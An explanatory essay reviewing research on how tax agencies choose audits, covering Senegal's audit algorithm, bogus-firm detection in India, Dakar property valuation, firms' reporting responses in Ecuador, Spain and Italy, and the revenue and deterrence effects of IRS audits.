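The revised version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' audits, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. Versions circulated in 2025 put the first two figures at 18 points and 89%. At 89%, the algorithm's audits would have detected about a ninth as much evasion as the inspectors' audits, while at 47% they detected slightly more than half as much. World Bank reviewers reran the code in January 2026 and reproduced every result in the main part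 of the paper (Reyes Retana and Smith 2026, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*). That makes a calculation error less likely, but it does not test the study's design.

Governments sometimes stop inspectors from choosing which firms to audit because inspectors might demand bribes from the firms they choose or spare the firms that pay. However, the algorithm did not reduce corruption. One likely reason is that it only selected the firms, and inspectors still ran the audits and negotiated the amount owed. Inspectors send the firm an initial estimate, then typically lower it after the firm responds and before confirming it. Firms also rated the algorithm's audits less positively, according to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*.

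### Poor choices or reluctant inspectors

The main results could arise even if the algorithm selected firms as well as the inspectors did. Suppose each list contains 100 firms, and every firm hides 10 million francs. Inspectors audit 60 firms from their own list and find 80% of what those firms hide, or 480 million francs. They audit 43 from the algorithm's list with less effort and find 60%, or 258 million. Audits from the algorithm's list therefore detect 46% less in total, although the two lists are equally good.

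Inspectors could behave this way because they knew which cases were not their own. The researchers had marked those cases as "New methods" in the spreadsheets. The director general urged inspectors to alternate between the lists, but the experiment did not change their pay or career incentives.

The 2022 version of the study has the most detail on what inspectors did, but its results are preliminary. Inspectors were less likely to start the algorithm's cases than their own at almost every level of firm size. Brockmeyer reports in a later abstract of *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* that observable differences between the firms could not explain the gap. In the 2019 program, inspectors spent an average of 41 days on their own cases and 19 on the algorithm's.

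These figures suggest lower effort but don't prove it. An audit may end sooner because there is little to find, and Brockmeyer contrasts the speed of the algorithm's audits with their weaker results. Inspectors may also have had good reasons to skip a case, such as knowing from information the algorithm lacked that a flagged firm had closed.

Outside records help to distinguish these explanations. Among firms without such records, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to start a full audit if the algorithm had chosen it. Among firms with records, the gap was only about 1 point. Once begun, the algorithm's full audits were 11 points less likely than the inspectors' to find unpaid tax at firms without records, but about 10 points more likely to find it at firms with them. If inspectors had just disliked cases from a computer, they would have neglected both groups. Much of their reluctance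 therefore looks like a response to weak evidence, although firms with outside records also tend to be larger, and inspectors prefer large firms.

The random desk audits provide another check because inspectors could not tell them from the algorithm's cases. Any reluctance to work on cases they had not chosen should therefore have affected both groups about equally. Inspectors started 43% of the algorithm's desk audits and 39% of the random ones in the 2018 program, and 24% and 25% in 2019. Among the desk audits they started, the algorithm's were 8 percentage points less likely than the inspectors' own to find unpaid tax, and the random ones were 15 points less likely. The algorithm's score was therefore probably better than chance, but inspectors started only 119 random audits, so the 7-point difference between the algorithm's audits and the random ones is imprecise. The 8-point gap between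 the inspectors' audits and the algorithm's could reflect better choices by inspectors, more effort on their own cases, or both.

Inspectors also chose larger firms than the algorithm did. In the 2019 program, average annual turnover was 463 million francs among the inspectors' choices, 290 million among the algorithm's, and 162 million among all firms. Inspectors almost never chose firms that reported less than 16 million francs in turnover. The algorithm chose some, partly because it treated low reported turnover as a sign of risk. In the preliminary results, both methods found similar evasion as a share of turnover, so audits of larger firms would detect more evasion in francs. This part of the gap arises because the algorithm's score ranks firms by how suspicious their returns look, not by how much money an audit would find.

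A more sophisticated algorithm probably would not have solved the problem. Bachas and colleagues estimate that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They consider their results consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The International Growth Centre instead calls implementation the main bottleneck. The evidence supports both accounts, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, because inspectors always knew which cases were their own. A cleaner test would combine all the cases in one list that doesn't show how each was selected, and have inspectors audit their colleagues' choices as well as the algorithm's.

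Better access to data also had little effect. For some desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors the main warning signs or an organized file of the firm's data. This made inspectors 3.5 percentage points more likely to start a case but did not increase the evasion they found.

An algorithm can also disrupt how an agency divides its work. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive case lists from either managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. Something similar may have happened with Senegal's desk audits. Inspectors there specialize by sector or area, but the researchers assigned the algorithm's cases to inspectors within each office at random, according to the experiment's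 registration by Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018), *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*. This explanation is less likely for the full audits, where inspectors were most reluctant, because the researchers did not assign those cases this way.

Between 2018 and 2020, 73% of the desk audits and 47% of the full audits that Senegal's inspectors started were outside the annual program. The algorithm chose about half of the planned audits, but only 11% of the desk audits and 22% of the full audits that inspectors started. Even a much better algorithm would therefore have had a limited effect on the agency's total results.

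### Finding Indian firms that exist only on paper

In India, researchers tried to find bogus firms, which exist only on paper and help other businesses evade tax. Under a value-added tax (VAT), a business pays the government the tax it collects from customers minus the tax it has paid to suppliers. If a shop collects 18,000 rupees in VAT and buys a fake invoice showing that it paid a supplier 15,000 in VAT, it pays the government only 3,000. The supplier was supposed to pay the other 15,000, but it is a bogus firm that disappears without paying.

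*Who's bogus?* (2018) describes a model that searches for bogus firms in VAT returns from Delhi. Its training data label only the bogus firms that the tax department has caught. Any other firm might be legitimate, or bogus and not yet caught. Ordinary audit data include at least some returns that an examiner checked and found to be correct, but the Delhi data include no firms confirmed as legitimate.

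A model trained to separate caught firms from all others learns the probability that the department will catch a firm. If officials never mistake a legitimate firm for a bogus one, then

P(caught | x) = P(bogus | x) × P(caught | bogus, x)

where *x* is the information on the firm's returns. The last term is the department's catch rate for bogus firms of that kind. If the catch rate is the same for all kinds of firms, ranking them by their chance of being caught also ranks them correctly by their chance of being bogus. But suppose 10% of scrap dealers are bogus and officials catch 60% of those, while 20% of electronics wholesalers are bogus and officials catch 10%. The labels will mark 6% of scrap dealers and 2% of wholesalers as bogus. A model trained on them will rank scrap dealers as riskier, even though wholesalers are twice as likely to be bogus.

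A test on other past records could easily miss this mistake. If the model correctly flags a bogus wholesaler that nobody has caught, the test will count the flag as a false alarm.

The researchers estimated that the department could have saved $40 million in revenue by acting on the model's recommendations at an earlier date. They used only information the department had at that time, so the model could not benefit from later discoveries. However, the estimate assumes that officials would have acted on the recommendations.

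### Accurate predictions without more enforcement

In a later field experiment, reported in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state and used it to choose firms for field inspections. They left a random group of firms uninspected for comparison. The model identified nonexistent firms accurately in simulations and in the field, but the inspections did not significantly increase cancellations of fraudulent registrations or the amount of tax recovered.

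Accuracy and effect answer different questions:

accuracy = share of inspected firms that do not exist

effect = cancellation rate with inspections − cancellation rate without them

Suppose inspectors visit 100 flagged firms and find that 70 do not exist, and the department cancels 45 registrations. Among 100 similar firms that the researchers withheld, it cancels 40 anyway through its usual work. The model is right about 70% of the firms that inspectors visit, but the inspections add only 5 cancellations. Without the withheld group, the department might credit the model with all 45. (With groups this small, a difference of 5 could easily be due to chance. An insignificant result therefore doesn't prove that the inspections had no effect.)

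Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons, based on how the department operates, for the gap between accuracy and effect. One is selection bias. The model learned from firms the department had already caught, so it may have been best at recognizing the kinds of firms officials would find without it. That would produce a high cancellation rate in the withheld group, like the 40 in the example.

A related problem, according to the International Growth Centre, is that the labels were proxies that did not fully match violations on which the department could take legal action. For instance, an inspector might find an empty office where a firm claims to operate, but officials may need more evidence to cancel its registration or show that it owes tax. This could explain why 25 of the 70 nonexistent firms in the example kept their registrations.

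The other reason is that the model did not fit well with the department's existing systems. According to the International Growth Centre, workflow problems and limited resources kept staff from following up on many findings. Recovering the tax is probably even harder than canceling a registration, because a firm without real operations may have nothing to seize, and the businesses that used its invoices may each require a separate case.

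Making some inspections random would reduce the selection bias, but a backlog of cancellations requires more staff or simpler procedures. A more accurate model trained on the old labels might achieve little, because it would only better predict whom the department already catches.

Accurate predictions can still be useful when officials can act on them quickly. The International Growth Centre describes an algorithm for customs inspections in Paraguay that appears to raise the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18% to 73% and reduce full inspections by about 70%. At those rates, officers who would have found 18 fraudulent shipments in 100 inspections would find about 22 in 30. Customs officers have the goods in front of them, which probably makes it easier to act on what they find.

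### Property values in Dakar

An algorithm did much better than officials at another tax task in Senegal, estimating property values. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied how the government does this in Dakar, the capital. Property tax depends on the annual rent a property earns or could earn, but most rental agreements are informal, so the government has few records of market rents. Officials traditionally visited properties and used their judgment.

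The researchers randomly divided 94 small neighborhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. Officials estimated property values as before in one group, while in the other an algorithm estimated them from satellite images and property characteristics that officials had recorded. The researchers also applied a simpler algorithm to the second group that used only location and built area, which they could measure remotely. They compared the estimates from all three methods with certified real estate assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

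The algorithm that used officials' data reduced the average gap between the estimate and the assessor's value by 45%. The remote algorithm reduced it by 56%, even though it had fit the development data less well. Officials had recorded some property characteristics incorrectly, and those errors made the algorithm that used their data less accurate in practice. As in India, performance on the development data did not fully predict performance in the field.

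Officials undervalued expensive properties most. Under their valuations, owners in the top fifth by property value faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. The tax code implied rates of 8.6% and 4.4%, respectively. The remote algorithm raised the rate in the top fifth to 6.6%. Tax payments were 35 times the cost of assessment under the algorithm, compared with 8.5 times under officials.

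The researchers used assessors' valuations both to build the algorithms and to judge them, which could favor the algorithms. They therefore tested the algorithms on properties not used for calibration. They also built versions using property values from their own surveys. These versions were less accurate but still did better than officials.

Differences between the tasks may explain why the algorithm succeeded here but not in choosing audits. The researchers could pay assessors to value any property they wanted, so they had 4,916 reliable examples on which to build the algorithms and no selective labels problem. Senegal's audit score had no comparable data on evasion. Property is also harder to hide than unreported sales, because a large house is visible in satellite images.

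Knebelmann and colleagues also describe the audit inspectors as highly skilled, whereas the officials who valued property knew little about market values. Those officials undervalued expensive properties even when they worked from photographs in an experiment and had nothing to gain from favoring the owner, which suggests that ignorance was a bigger problem than corruption. They also valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired.

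The property tax algorithm's output was also closer to the final decision, because its estimate could go directly onto the tax roll, while the audit score only gave inspectors a list of firms to investigate. Someone still had to collect the property tax, but nobody had to value the property again. The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they cannot show which difference mattered most.

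Local knowledge gave Dakar's officials an advantage with the cheapest properties. They were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue properties in the bottom fifth, and their accuracy came much closer to the algorithm's when they met the owner or the property was rented. The researchers suggest having officials value the bottom fifth if the government particularly wants to avoid overtaxing it, and using the remote algorithm for everything else.

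## Ecuador and Spain: how firms respond to what the tax agency checks

Dakar's property algorithm benefited from the fact that owners can't easily change how a house looks in a satellite image. But taxpayers fill in most of the figures on a tax return themselves and can change what they report. Studies of Ecuador and Spain show how firms respond when they know which figure the agency checks.

### Ecuador: matching revenue and raising costs

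In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax agency emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to file corrected tax returns for 2008 to 2010. Each firm had reported less revenue than the agency had calculated from customers' purchase reports, credit card sales, and customs and bank records. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared the returns before and after the notices. Firms that received no notice almost never amended old returns, so the notices very probably caused the amendments that followed. Because those years were over, firms could change only what they reported, not what they had bought or sold.

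Most firms did nothing, while between 11% and 19% filed an amended return, depending on the year. Some emails never arrived, and the agency could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered a written notice by hand, which was expensive.

The notices for 2009 and 2010 stated the agency's revenue figure, and 36% of the firms that amended their returns reported exactly that amount. Firms that raised their reported revenue raised it by an average of 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy. But across all three years, they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents per dollar of added revenue. Taxable profit therefore rose by only 3.7 cents per dollar of discrepancy (0.04 × 0.93).

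The study includes a sample notice to a firm that had declared $190,500 in revenue when the agency calculated $255,300. Suppose this firm had reported costs of $180,500, and it now raises its reported revenue to the agency's figure and its reported costs by the average proportion. Firms in Ecuador give 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the tax is 21.25% of profit.

| | Before the notice | After the notice | If costs had stayed the same |
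|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
| Discrepancy with the agency's figure | $64,800 | $0 | $0 |
| Reported costs | $180,500 | $242,708 | $180,500 |
| Reported profit | $10,000 | $12,592 | $74,800 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 5.2% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Tax | $2,125 | $2,676 | $15,895 |

The discrepancy is gone, but the tax has risen by $551 instead of $13,770. If the agency judged its notices by how many discrepancies they resolved, this firm would count as a complete success. The firm's profit rate has also barely changed. Agency staff said this rate was a key factor in choosing audits, and many owners and accountants said they paid close attention to it.

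The notices brought in about $2 million. If the firms that amended their returns had matched the agency's figures and changed nothing else, they would have paid around $23 million more.

Some of the added costs may have been real. A firm that wants to avoid an audit has reason to omit both revenue and costs, so that it looks small but has an ordinary profit rate. Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of all returns reported lower costs than other records showed. Forgetfulness is a less likely explanation, because 28% of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue. Firms also tended to add costs that are hard to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs." The researchers conclude that at least some of the new costs were probably fake. To find out which, the agency would need to conduct the in-person audits that the cross-checks were supposed to make less necessary.

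Small businesses in the United States responded in much the same way when the IRS began receiving reports of their credit card sales. They reported 24% more revenue but offset it with higher expenses, according to a study by Joel Slemrod and colleagues described in *Enforcement in Value Added Tax* (Mittal and Mahajan, 2017). The house painter could likewise offset higher reported revenue by claiming more van expenses.

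### Delhi: comparing buyers' and sellers' reports

Ecuadorian firms could cancel out the added revenue because other records covered only part of their costs. A VAT system can make this harder, since a buyer's claim for a credit should match a sale the supplier reported. In 2012 Delhi began requiring firms to list their sales and purchases by trading partner, so the tax department could compare the two sides by computer. Mittal and Mahajan studied the effect by comparing wholesalers with retailers. Wholesalers sell mostly to other registered firms, while retailers sell to many consumers, who don't file VAT returns.

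Wholesalers' average tax payments rose by 49% relative to retailers'. This estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 21% to 78%) because it depends heavily on a few very large firms. The top 1% of wholesalers accounted for about 90% of the increase, and a special unit monitored nearly all of them. The same unit monitored 80% of the top 1% of retailers, but their payments did not rise comparably. Cross-checks therefore seem to work best on closely monitored firms, and close monitoring seems to achieve less when there are few records to check.

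In the first year, firms also claimed more credit in the totals on the main return than their itemized lists supported. The department's computers did not check whether the lists added up to those totals. The department then closed this loophole.

Collusion would be harder to stop. Retailers reported that 43% of their sales went to registered firms, which is surprisingly high. Some of these may be real sales to smaller shops, but Mittal and Mahajan suspect that some retailers sell to the public and then, for a fee, report the sale under the name of a firm that wants a tax credit. For example, a retailer might collect 5,000 rupees in VAT from ordinary customers and report a construction company as the buyer, and the company would then claim a credit of 5,000 rupees. The two reports would match, and the government would lose all the VAT it collected on the sale.

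Pakistan went further and let a computerized risk system accept or reject VAT credits in real time. *Using computerized information to enforce VAT* (Shah, 2026) reports that credit claims fell by half and that about 10% of the affected firms turned out to be fake. Cross-checks followed by audits and recovery attempts had not been enough to deter false claims. Blocking a credit avoids having to recover money from a firm that has disappeared. However, the fall in claims overstates the fall in fraud if the system also rejects valid claims or discourages honest firms from making them.

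Better records do not always improve compliance. Senegal required large firms to file and pay taxes online from 2017. Czajka, Diouf and Santoro (2026), in *Do Electronic Filing and Payment Increase Tax Compliance?*, found no clear short-run gain in compliance. They did find, using the new data, that paper filing had understated formal employment by at least 20%.

Detailed reporting is also expensive for firms. Complying can cost small firms more than the VAT they pay, while it costs large firms about 15–20% of their VAT, according to the International Growth Centre's *Digital VAT enforcement*. More than 40 countries now require VAT reports on individual transactions, according to the Centre's *When enforcement goes digital* (2026), which cites an estimate by Ahmed and colleagues that electronic reporting raised VAT payments in Pakistan by nearly 30%. *At What Cost? Curtailing Tax Evasion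 in a Digital World* (November 2026), by Muhammad Ahmed, Mohamed Badran, Nasreen Nawaz and Mazhar Waseem, examines the tradeoff between revenue and costs.

In Delhi, every registered firm had to itemize its transactions, although most of the measured gain came from a few large wholesalers. Exempting small firms would spare them this work, but it would require a size limit, which would give firms near the limit a reason to look smaller than they are.

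### Spain: staying below the threshold

Since 1995, a special unit of Spain's tax agency has monitored firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the agency. Tax rates are the same on both sides of the threshold. In *Under the Radar* (working paper 2015, published 2018), Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that an unusually large number of firms reported revenue just below €6 million.

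To measure this clustering, the researchers estimated how many firms would have reported each level of revenue without the unit. They counted the firms in each narrow range of revenue, fitted a smooth curve to the counts, excluding the ranges near the €6 million threshold, and used the curve to predict the counts in those ranges. More firms than predicted reported revenue just below the threshold, and fewer reported revenue just above it. Firms that moved below the threshold should account for both differences, so the researchers extended the upper limit of the excluded ranges until the surplus and the shortfall were about equal.

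They converted the surplus into euros with a simple ratio:

average reduction in reported revenue = surplus firms below the threshold / predicted number of firms per euro of revenue at the threshold

Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms for every €100,000 of revenue, and there are 94 surplus firms. Without the unit, those firms would fill the first €94,000 above the threshold, so the average reduction is €94,000. The researchers estimated this same reduction for 1995–2007, about 1.6% of revenue.

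This average includes firms that could have moved below the threshold but did not. Some may be honest, and others may find it too costly to hide sales, which can require keeping a second set of accounts or refusing card payments. The researchers' figures imply that about two thirds of the firms just above the threshold stayed there, so the 94 surplus firms must have come from a range roughly three times as wide as if every firm had moved. With this correction, firms that did move reduced their reported revenue by at least €276,000 on average. The upper estimate is €520,000, the distance above the threshold at which the number of firms returns to the curve.

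Firms could cluster below €6 million by underreporting sales or by actually selling less, so clustering alone doesn't prove evasion. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez tested this by comparing reported inputs. Firms that held down their sales would be more productive than others of their size, so they should spend less on both materials and wages per euro of revenue. Instead, firms just below the threshold reported higher spending on materials and lower spending on wages than those just above it. This fits evasion, since overstating purchases reduces VAT and profit tax, while understating wages reduces payroll tax. Reduced sales alone cannot explain the clustering, though the pattern does not prove what caused it.

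The clustering was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Firms that sell to other businesses leave more records, so they face more risk when officials have time to read them. This agrees with the evidence from Delhi.

The researchers estimate that Spain would gain substantially from monitoring smaller firms as closely as larger ones. If it lowered the threshold to €4 million, however, firms would probably cluster just below that instead. Spain could avoid this by increasing monitoring gradually with revenue. If the chance of an audit rose steadily between €5 million and €7 million, a firm in that range that hid €100,000 of revenue would lower its chance of an audit by only a twentieth of the total increase.

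### Secret and published rules

Spanish firms could aim for just under €6 million only because they knew the threshold. Tax agencies often keep their selection rules secret to prevent this. Ecuador's agency also kept its method for choosing firms confidential, but its notices give some evidence about the effects of disclosing what an agency knows.

The notices about 2008 did not state the agency's revenue figure. Firms that responded by raising their reported revenue did so by only 36 cents per dollar of discrepancy, compared with 93 cents when they knew the figure. Disclosure appears to have increased reported revenue but not taxable profit, because firms also raised their reported costs by about 94 cents per dollar of added revenue for 2008, 103 cents for 2009 and 99 cents for 2010. This is weak evidence about disclosure, since the years differed in other ways. Still, the agency's records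 missed many sales, so by stating its figure the agency also told firms how much of their revenue it had not found.

Keeping the audit rule secret also has limits. Ecuadorian firms watched their profit rates even though the agency had not published its rule. A tax preparer with thousands of clients can learn much more from who gets audited than any one client can.

A published rule sometimes raises compliance. Italy told small businesses how much revenue they had to declare to face a lower risk of audit. If the threshold for a certain kind of shop is €150,000, an owner who would otherwise declare €120,000 may raise the figure to €150,000, while one who would otherwise declare €170,000 may lower it to the same amount. Whether total declared revenue rises depends on how many businesses raise their figures.

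DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) studied more than 26 million of these filings and found that businesses clustered on the safe side of the threshold. They estimate that declared revenue was still 6.3–7.7% higher than it would have been with secret thresholds, though this estimate comes from a model of business behavior, not a trial. A later reform widened the difference in audit risk between the two sides. Businesses above the threshold tended to become less compliant relative to others and those below it more compliant, but average reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2% over six years. Given the findings from Ecuador, this rise in profits is more reassuring than a rise in revenue would be.

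Italy and Spain both published a threshold, but Italian businesses had to report more to lower their risk of audit, while Spanish firms had to report less. An agency that publishes a threshold should therefore make audits less likely on the side where it wants taxpayers to report.

Openness also helps outsiders find mistakes. Because the IRS's formulas are confidential, Elzayn and colleagues could only infer the objective behind them. An agency could publish its objective, its audit rates for different groups and its no-change rates while keeping the exact weights and cutoffs secret. Knowing that the agency ranks returns by total underreporting would help a dishonest taxpayer very little.

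### What random selection does to someone learning the rule

If an agency audits only returns above a certain score, someone who knows the cutoff can evade tax safely just below it. Random audits remove that certainty. Suppose the agency audits 1% of the returns below the cutoff, and a taxpayer who hides $1,000 of tax must pay it plus a 50% penalty if caught. The expected gain from hiding it is

0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $500 = $985

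Without random audits, the gain would be $1,000. The difference would hardly deter a person who cares only about money. The random audit rate would have to reach two thirds to eliminate the gain. A small random sample mainly helps the agency discover that people are hiding income below the cutoff, so it can change the rule.

Randomness also makes the rule harder to learn. Suppose a tax preparer wants to know whether high van expenses trigger audits. If the agency audits every return above a cutoff and none below it, a few test returns could show this. If it audits 5% of returns with high van expenses and 1% of the others, the preparer would need about 280 returns of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large preparer could do this in one season, but a painter who files once a year could never learn it from his own audits. Changing the model every year would make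 last year's results less useful.

### Gaming a machine-learned score

The evidence on gaming comes mostly from simple rules, such as those based on one revenue figure or one threshold, and there is much less on scores that a model calculates from hundreds of entries. The American and Italian simulations ranked returns filed before anyone used those models to select audits, so taxpayers had no chance to respond. The simulated gains could shrink once they did.

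A machine-learned score may be harder to game because no single entry determines it. But a taxpayer who knows that one hard-to-check entry, such as administrative costs, lowers the score can still game it without understanding the rest of the model. Models that rely on records from banks or customers should be more resistant, although the Delhi evidence suggests that trading partners may sometimes cooperate to produce matching records.

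Gaming a complex score would also be harder to detect. The Spanish researchers knew where to look for clustering, but each tree in a random forest has its own cutoffs, so any clustering would probably be spread across many small steps. An agency could look for gaming by comparing random audits from before and after it introduced a model. If the model gave lower scores to returns with high administrative costs, and those returns then became more common and more often wrong, that would be good evidence that taxpayers had learned to game it.

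## What recovered revenue leaves out: deterrence, burdens and staff incentives

The chance of an audit leads some people to report honestly and some firms to inflate their costs or stay just below a threshold. Recovered revenue measures none of these reactions, because it covers only what an audited taxpayer owed for the years examined. In theory, an agency's best audit policy can even be one whose audits recover nothing.

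### Audits that find nothing

*Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) compared random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the agency audits only people who report income below a set level. It found that cutoff rules do at least as well as random audits. *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998), a survey of the research, gives a numerical example, scaled here to 1,000 taxpayers.

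Incomes range evenly from $20,000 to $40,000, and the tax rate is 30%. Anyone caught hiding income pays the missing tax plus a penalty of twice that amount. An audit costs $500, and the agency can afford 200 of them. It announces that it will audit one in three people who report less than $32,000, and nobody else. (The survey prints the cutoff as $36,000, but that would require 267 audits.)

Suppose someone who earns $26,000 considers reporting $22,000, which would save $1,200 in tax. The expected gain is

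2/3 × $1,200 − 1/3 × $2,400 = $0

Lying therefore brings no advantage, and it would lose money if the agency audited slightly more often. In general, the audit probability needed to deter lying is 1/(1 + θ), where θ is the penalty as a multiple of the unpaid tax. With a 20% penalty, which is typical in the United States, the agency would have to audit five out of six low reports.

The 600 people who earn less than $32,000 report truthfully, and the agency audits 200 of them. The other 400 all report exactly $32,000, because reporting more would raise their tax and reporting less would risk an audit. They hide an average of $4,000 each, and the agency never audits them. The audits recover nothing, and the no-change rate is 100%.

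The table compares this policy with two alternatives. It assumes that nobody can plausibly report less than $20,000, so everyone reports that amount if the agency audits at random or not at all.

| Policy | Recovered by audits, including penalties | Total revenue after audit costs |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | $0 | $6.00 million |
| 200 random audits | $1.80 million | $7.70 million |
| 200 audits under the cutoff rule | $0 | $8.42 million |

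A manager who judged the policies by recovered revenue would choose random audits and lose $720,000. The cutoff rule works because it changes what people report before any audit.

The cutoff rule puts the whole burden of audits on honest people, whereas random audits in this example would always reach someone who had cheated. The model does not count this burden. At $643 per audit, the estimate of taxpayers' costs that Elzayn and colleagues used for mail audits, the burden would total about $129,000, more than the agency spends. The rule also favors higher earners, since someone who earns $40,000 pays the same $9,600 as someone who earns $32,000. Andreoni and colleagues note that an agency can offset this by setting separate cutoffs for different classes of taxpayers.

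*Hierarchical Design and Enforcement of Income-Tax Policies* (Sanchez and Sobel, 1993) derives the audit policy that maximizes revenue when taxpayers care only about the money they expect to keep. That policy divides reported incomes into at most three groups. Depending on how incomes are distributed, the agency may audit a middle group less often than the lowest one.

They also showed that a government would give the agency a smaller budget than the agency wants. An agency that maximizes revenue would keep auditing until the last dollar spent raised only one dollar. Society loses from that last dollar, because the audit uses an examiner's time while the tax only moves money from the taxpayer to the government.

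### Why the agency has to keep its promise

The cutoff rule depends on commitment, meaning the agency must follow its announced policy even after it has a reason not to. Once the returns arrive, the agency knows everyone below the cutoff was honest. If it moved its 200 audits to people who reported exactly $32,000, it would recover an average of $3,600 from each, or $720,000 in all, raising total revenue that year to $9.14 million.

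But if taxpayers expected this switch, low reports would carry no risk and they would stop reporting honestly. Andreoni and colleagues report a simulation of the same case in which the agency cannot commit. Net revenue falls to $7.52 million, more than 10% below the $8.42 million it could raise with commitment.

*The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models an agency that audits only if it expects to gain from the returns already filed. Taxpayers in the model have one of two incomes. If the tax is $6,000 on the lower income and $12,000 on the higher one, and the penalty for lying is $12,000, catching a high earner who reported the lower income brings in $18,000. At $500 per audit, auditing low reports pays for itself only when at least one in 36 is false.

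If fewer than one in 36 low reports were false, the agency would stop auditing and more high earners would lie. If more were false, it would audit every low report and high earners would stop lying, so the equilibrium is exactly one in 36. An agency that chooses audits by the net revenue they bring in cannot reduce evasion below the point where the average audit breaks even, however large its budget.

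Tax agencies seldom commit to a detailed audit rule. Computer matching comes close, as Caltech's *Engineering & Science* magazine (1986) pointed out, because people know that the IRS will notice if they report lower wages than their employer did. The DIF formula is secret, so it doesn't work as a commitment in this way. DiGregorio and Paradisi list Australia, Greece, Mexico, France and Israel among the countries that disclose some of their audit rules.

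The model also makes other strong assumptions: that taxpayers know the audit rule, that they care only about expected money, and that an audit finds all evasion. Andreoni and colleagues cite surveys in which many people had only a rough idea of the audit rate, and most had little idea how it changes with reported income. They also consider it a fundamental weakness that the model predicts no evasion among audited taxpayers, when real audits find plenty.

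The gain from commitment may also be modest in practice. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, fitted a related model to audits by INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labor taxes. They estimate that a cutoff rule would raise revenue by only about 5%, partly because the agency already collected more than 80% of the theoretical maximum. This estimate relies on the model to infer what unaudited firms were hiding.

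The models show that an agency can't tell from recovered revenue alone whether its audits are working, though they don't show that the IRS should aim for audits that recover nothing.

### Counting later payments

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) measures how much revenue IRS audits raise, both with and without the later tax payments of the people audited. It uses the agency's internal accounts and enforcement logs, which include audit costs beyond examiners' time.

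On average, audits for tax years 2010 to 2014 initially raised $2.17 per dollar spent. Audits of people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income raised $3.20 per dollar, and audits of the top 0.1% raised $6.30. Audits of the rich cost more, but the extra revenue more than made up for it.

These figures are averages, but a manager deciding whether to add audits needs to know how much the additional audits would raise. The researchers estimated the return on additional audits from a 40% drop in the number of audits between tax years 2010 and 2014. It was higher than the average return because an additional audit costs less than the average audit.

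They then used randomly selected audits to estimate how much more tax people paid in later years, and found that it was at least three times what the audit itself had raised. With these later payments included, an extra dollar spent on auditing people above the 90th income percentile raises more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median.

The effect on later payments was fairly similar across incomes, so including it does not change the order of the income groups, and people with high incomes still come first. If later payments are three times the initial revenue, the $12 consists of about $3 from the audit and $9 from later years, and the $5 consists of about $1.25 and $3.75 respectively.

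Counting the extra tax people pay in later years because they were audited changes how many audits are worth doing. For example, an audit that costs $1,000 and recovers $400 loses $600 on recovered revenue alone, but it gains $600 overall if it also leads the taxpayer to pay another $1,200 over the following years.

The ranking by income still conflicts with the simulation by Black and colleagues, which sent almost all audits to people with low incomes when it ranked returns by benefit per dollar. That simulation took its costs and its findings from different kinds of audits. Boning and colleagues measured both for the same audits, so their result is the better guide to where the IRS should add audits. However, their result describes the average return in each group under the selection methods of the time, and better selection could change it.

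Counting later tax payments could change which audits take priority, if those payments depend on the kind of audit. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that face-to-face audits generally raise later compliance, while mail audits sometimes reduce it. They cite average costs of $6,418 for a face-to-face audit and $564 for a mail audit. Suppose the first recovers $12,000 and the second $1,500. The mail audit then recovers more per dollar spent, $2.66 compared with $1.87. But if the face-to-face audit brings in another $36,000 in later years, three times the initial amount, and the mail audit brings in nothing more, the face-to-face audit raises more, about $7.48 per dollar.

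The estimate of later payments comes from audits of randomly selected people, and someone the IRS chose because of a suspicious return might react differently. The estimate also leaves out people who become more honest after hearing about someone else's audit. Any such effect would raise the true return above $12 or $5, and nobody knows whether it is equally large at every income.

### Claimants who stop claiming

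Later claims can fall after an audit for reasons other than deterrence. In *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (2023), the final version of their 2018 working paper, Guyton, Leibel and colleagues followed EITC claimants after a mail audit. They used parts of the selection process that were close to random to compare audited claimants with similar people who were not audited.

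In the years after their audits, people were less likely to claim the EITC or to file a tax return at all. Other taxpayers were more likely to claim the children these people had claimed. The audited people also appeared less likely to have wages, whether reported by an employer or only by themselves.

Some of these results suggest that the original claims were wrong. Self-reported wages fell more than employer-reported wages, and the fall was larger at the earnings that produce the maximum credit, as one would expect if some people had invented earnings to get the credit and then stopped. But an employer's report is hard to invent, so the fall in employer-reported wages suggests that some people worked less or moved to informal jobs.

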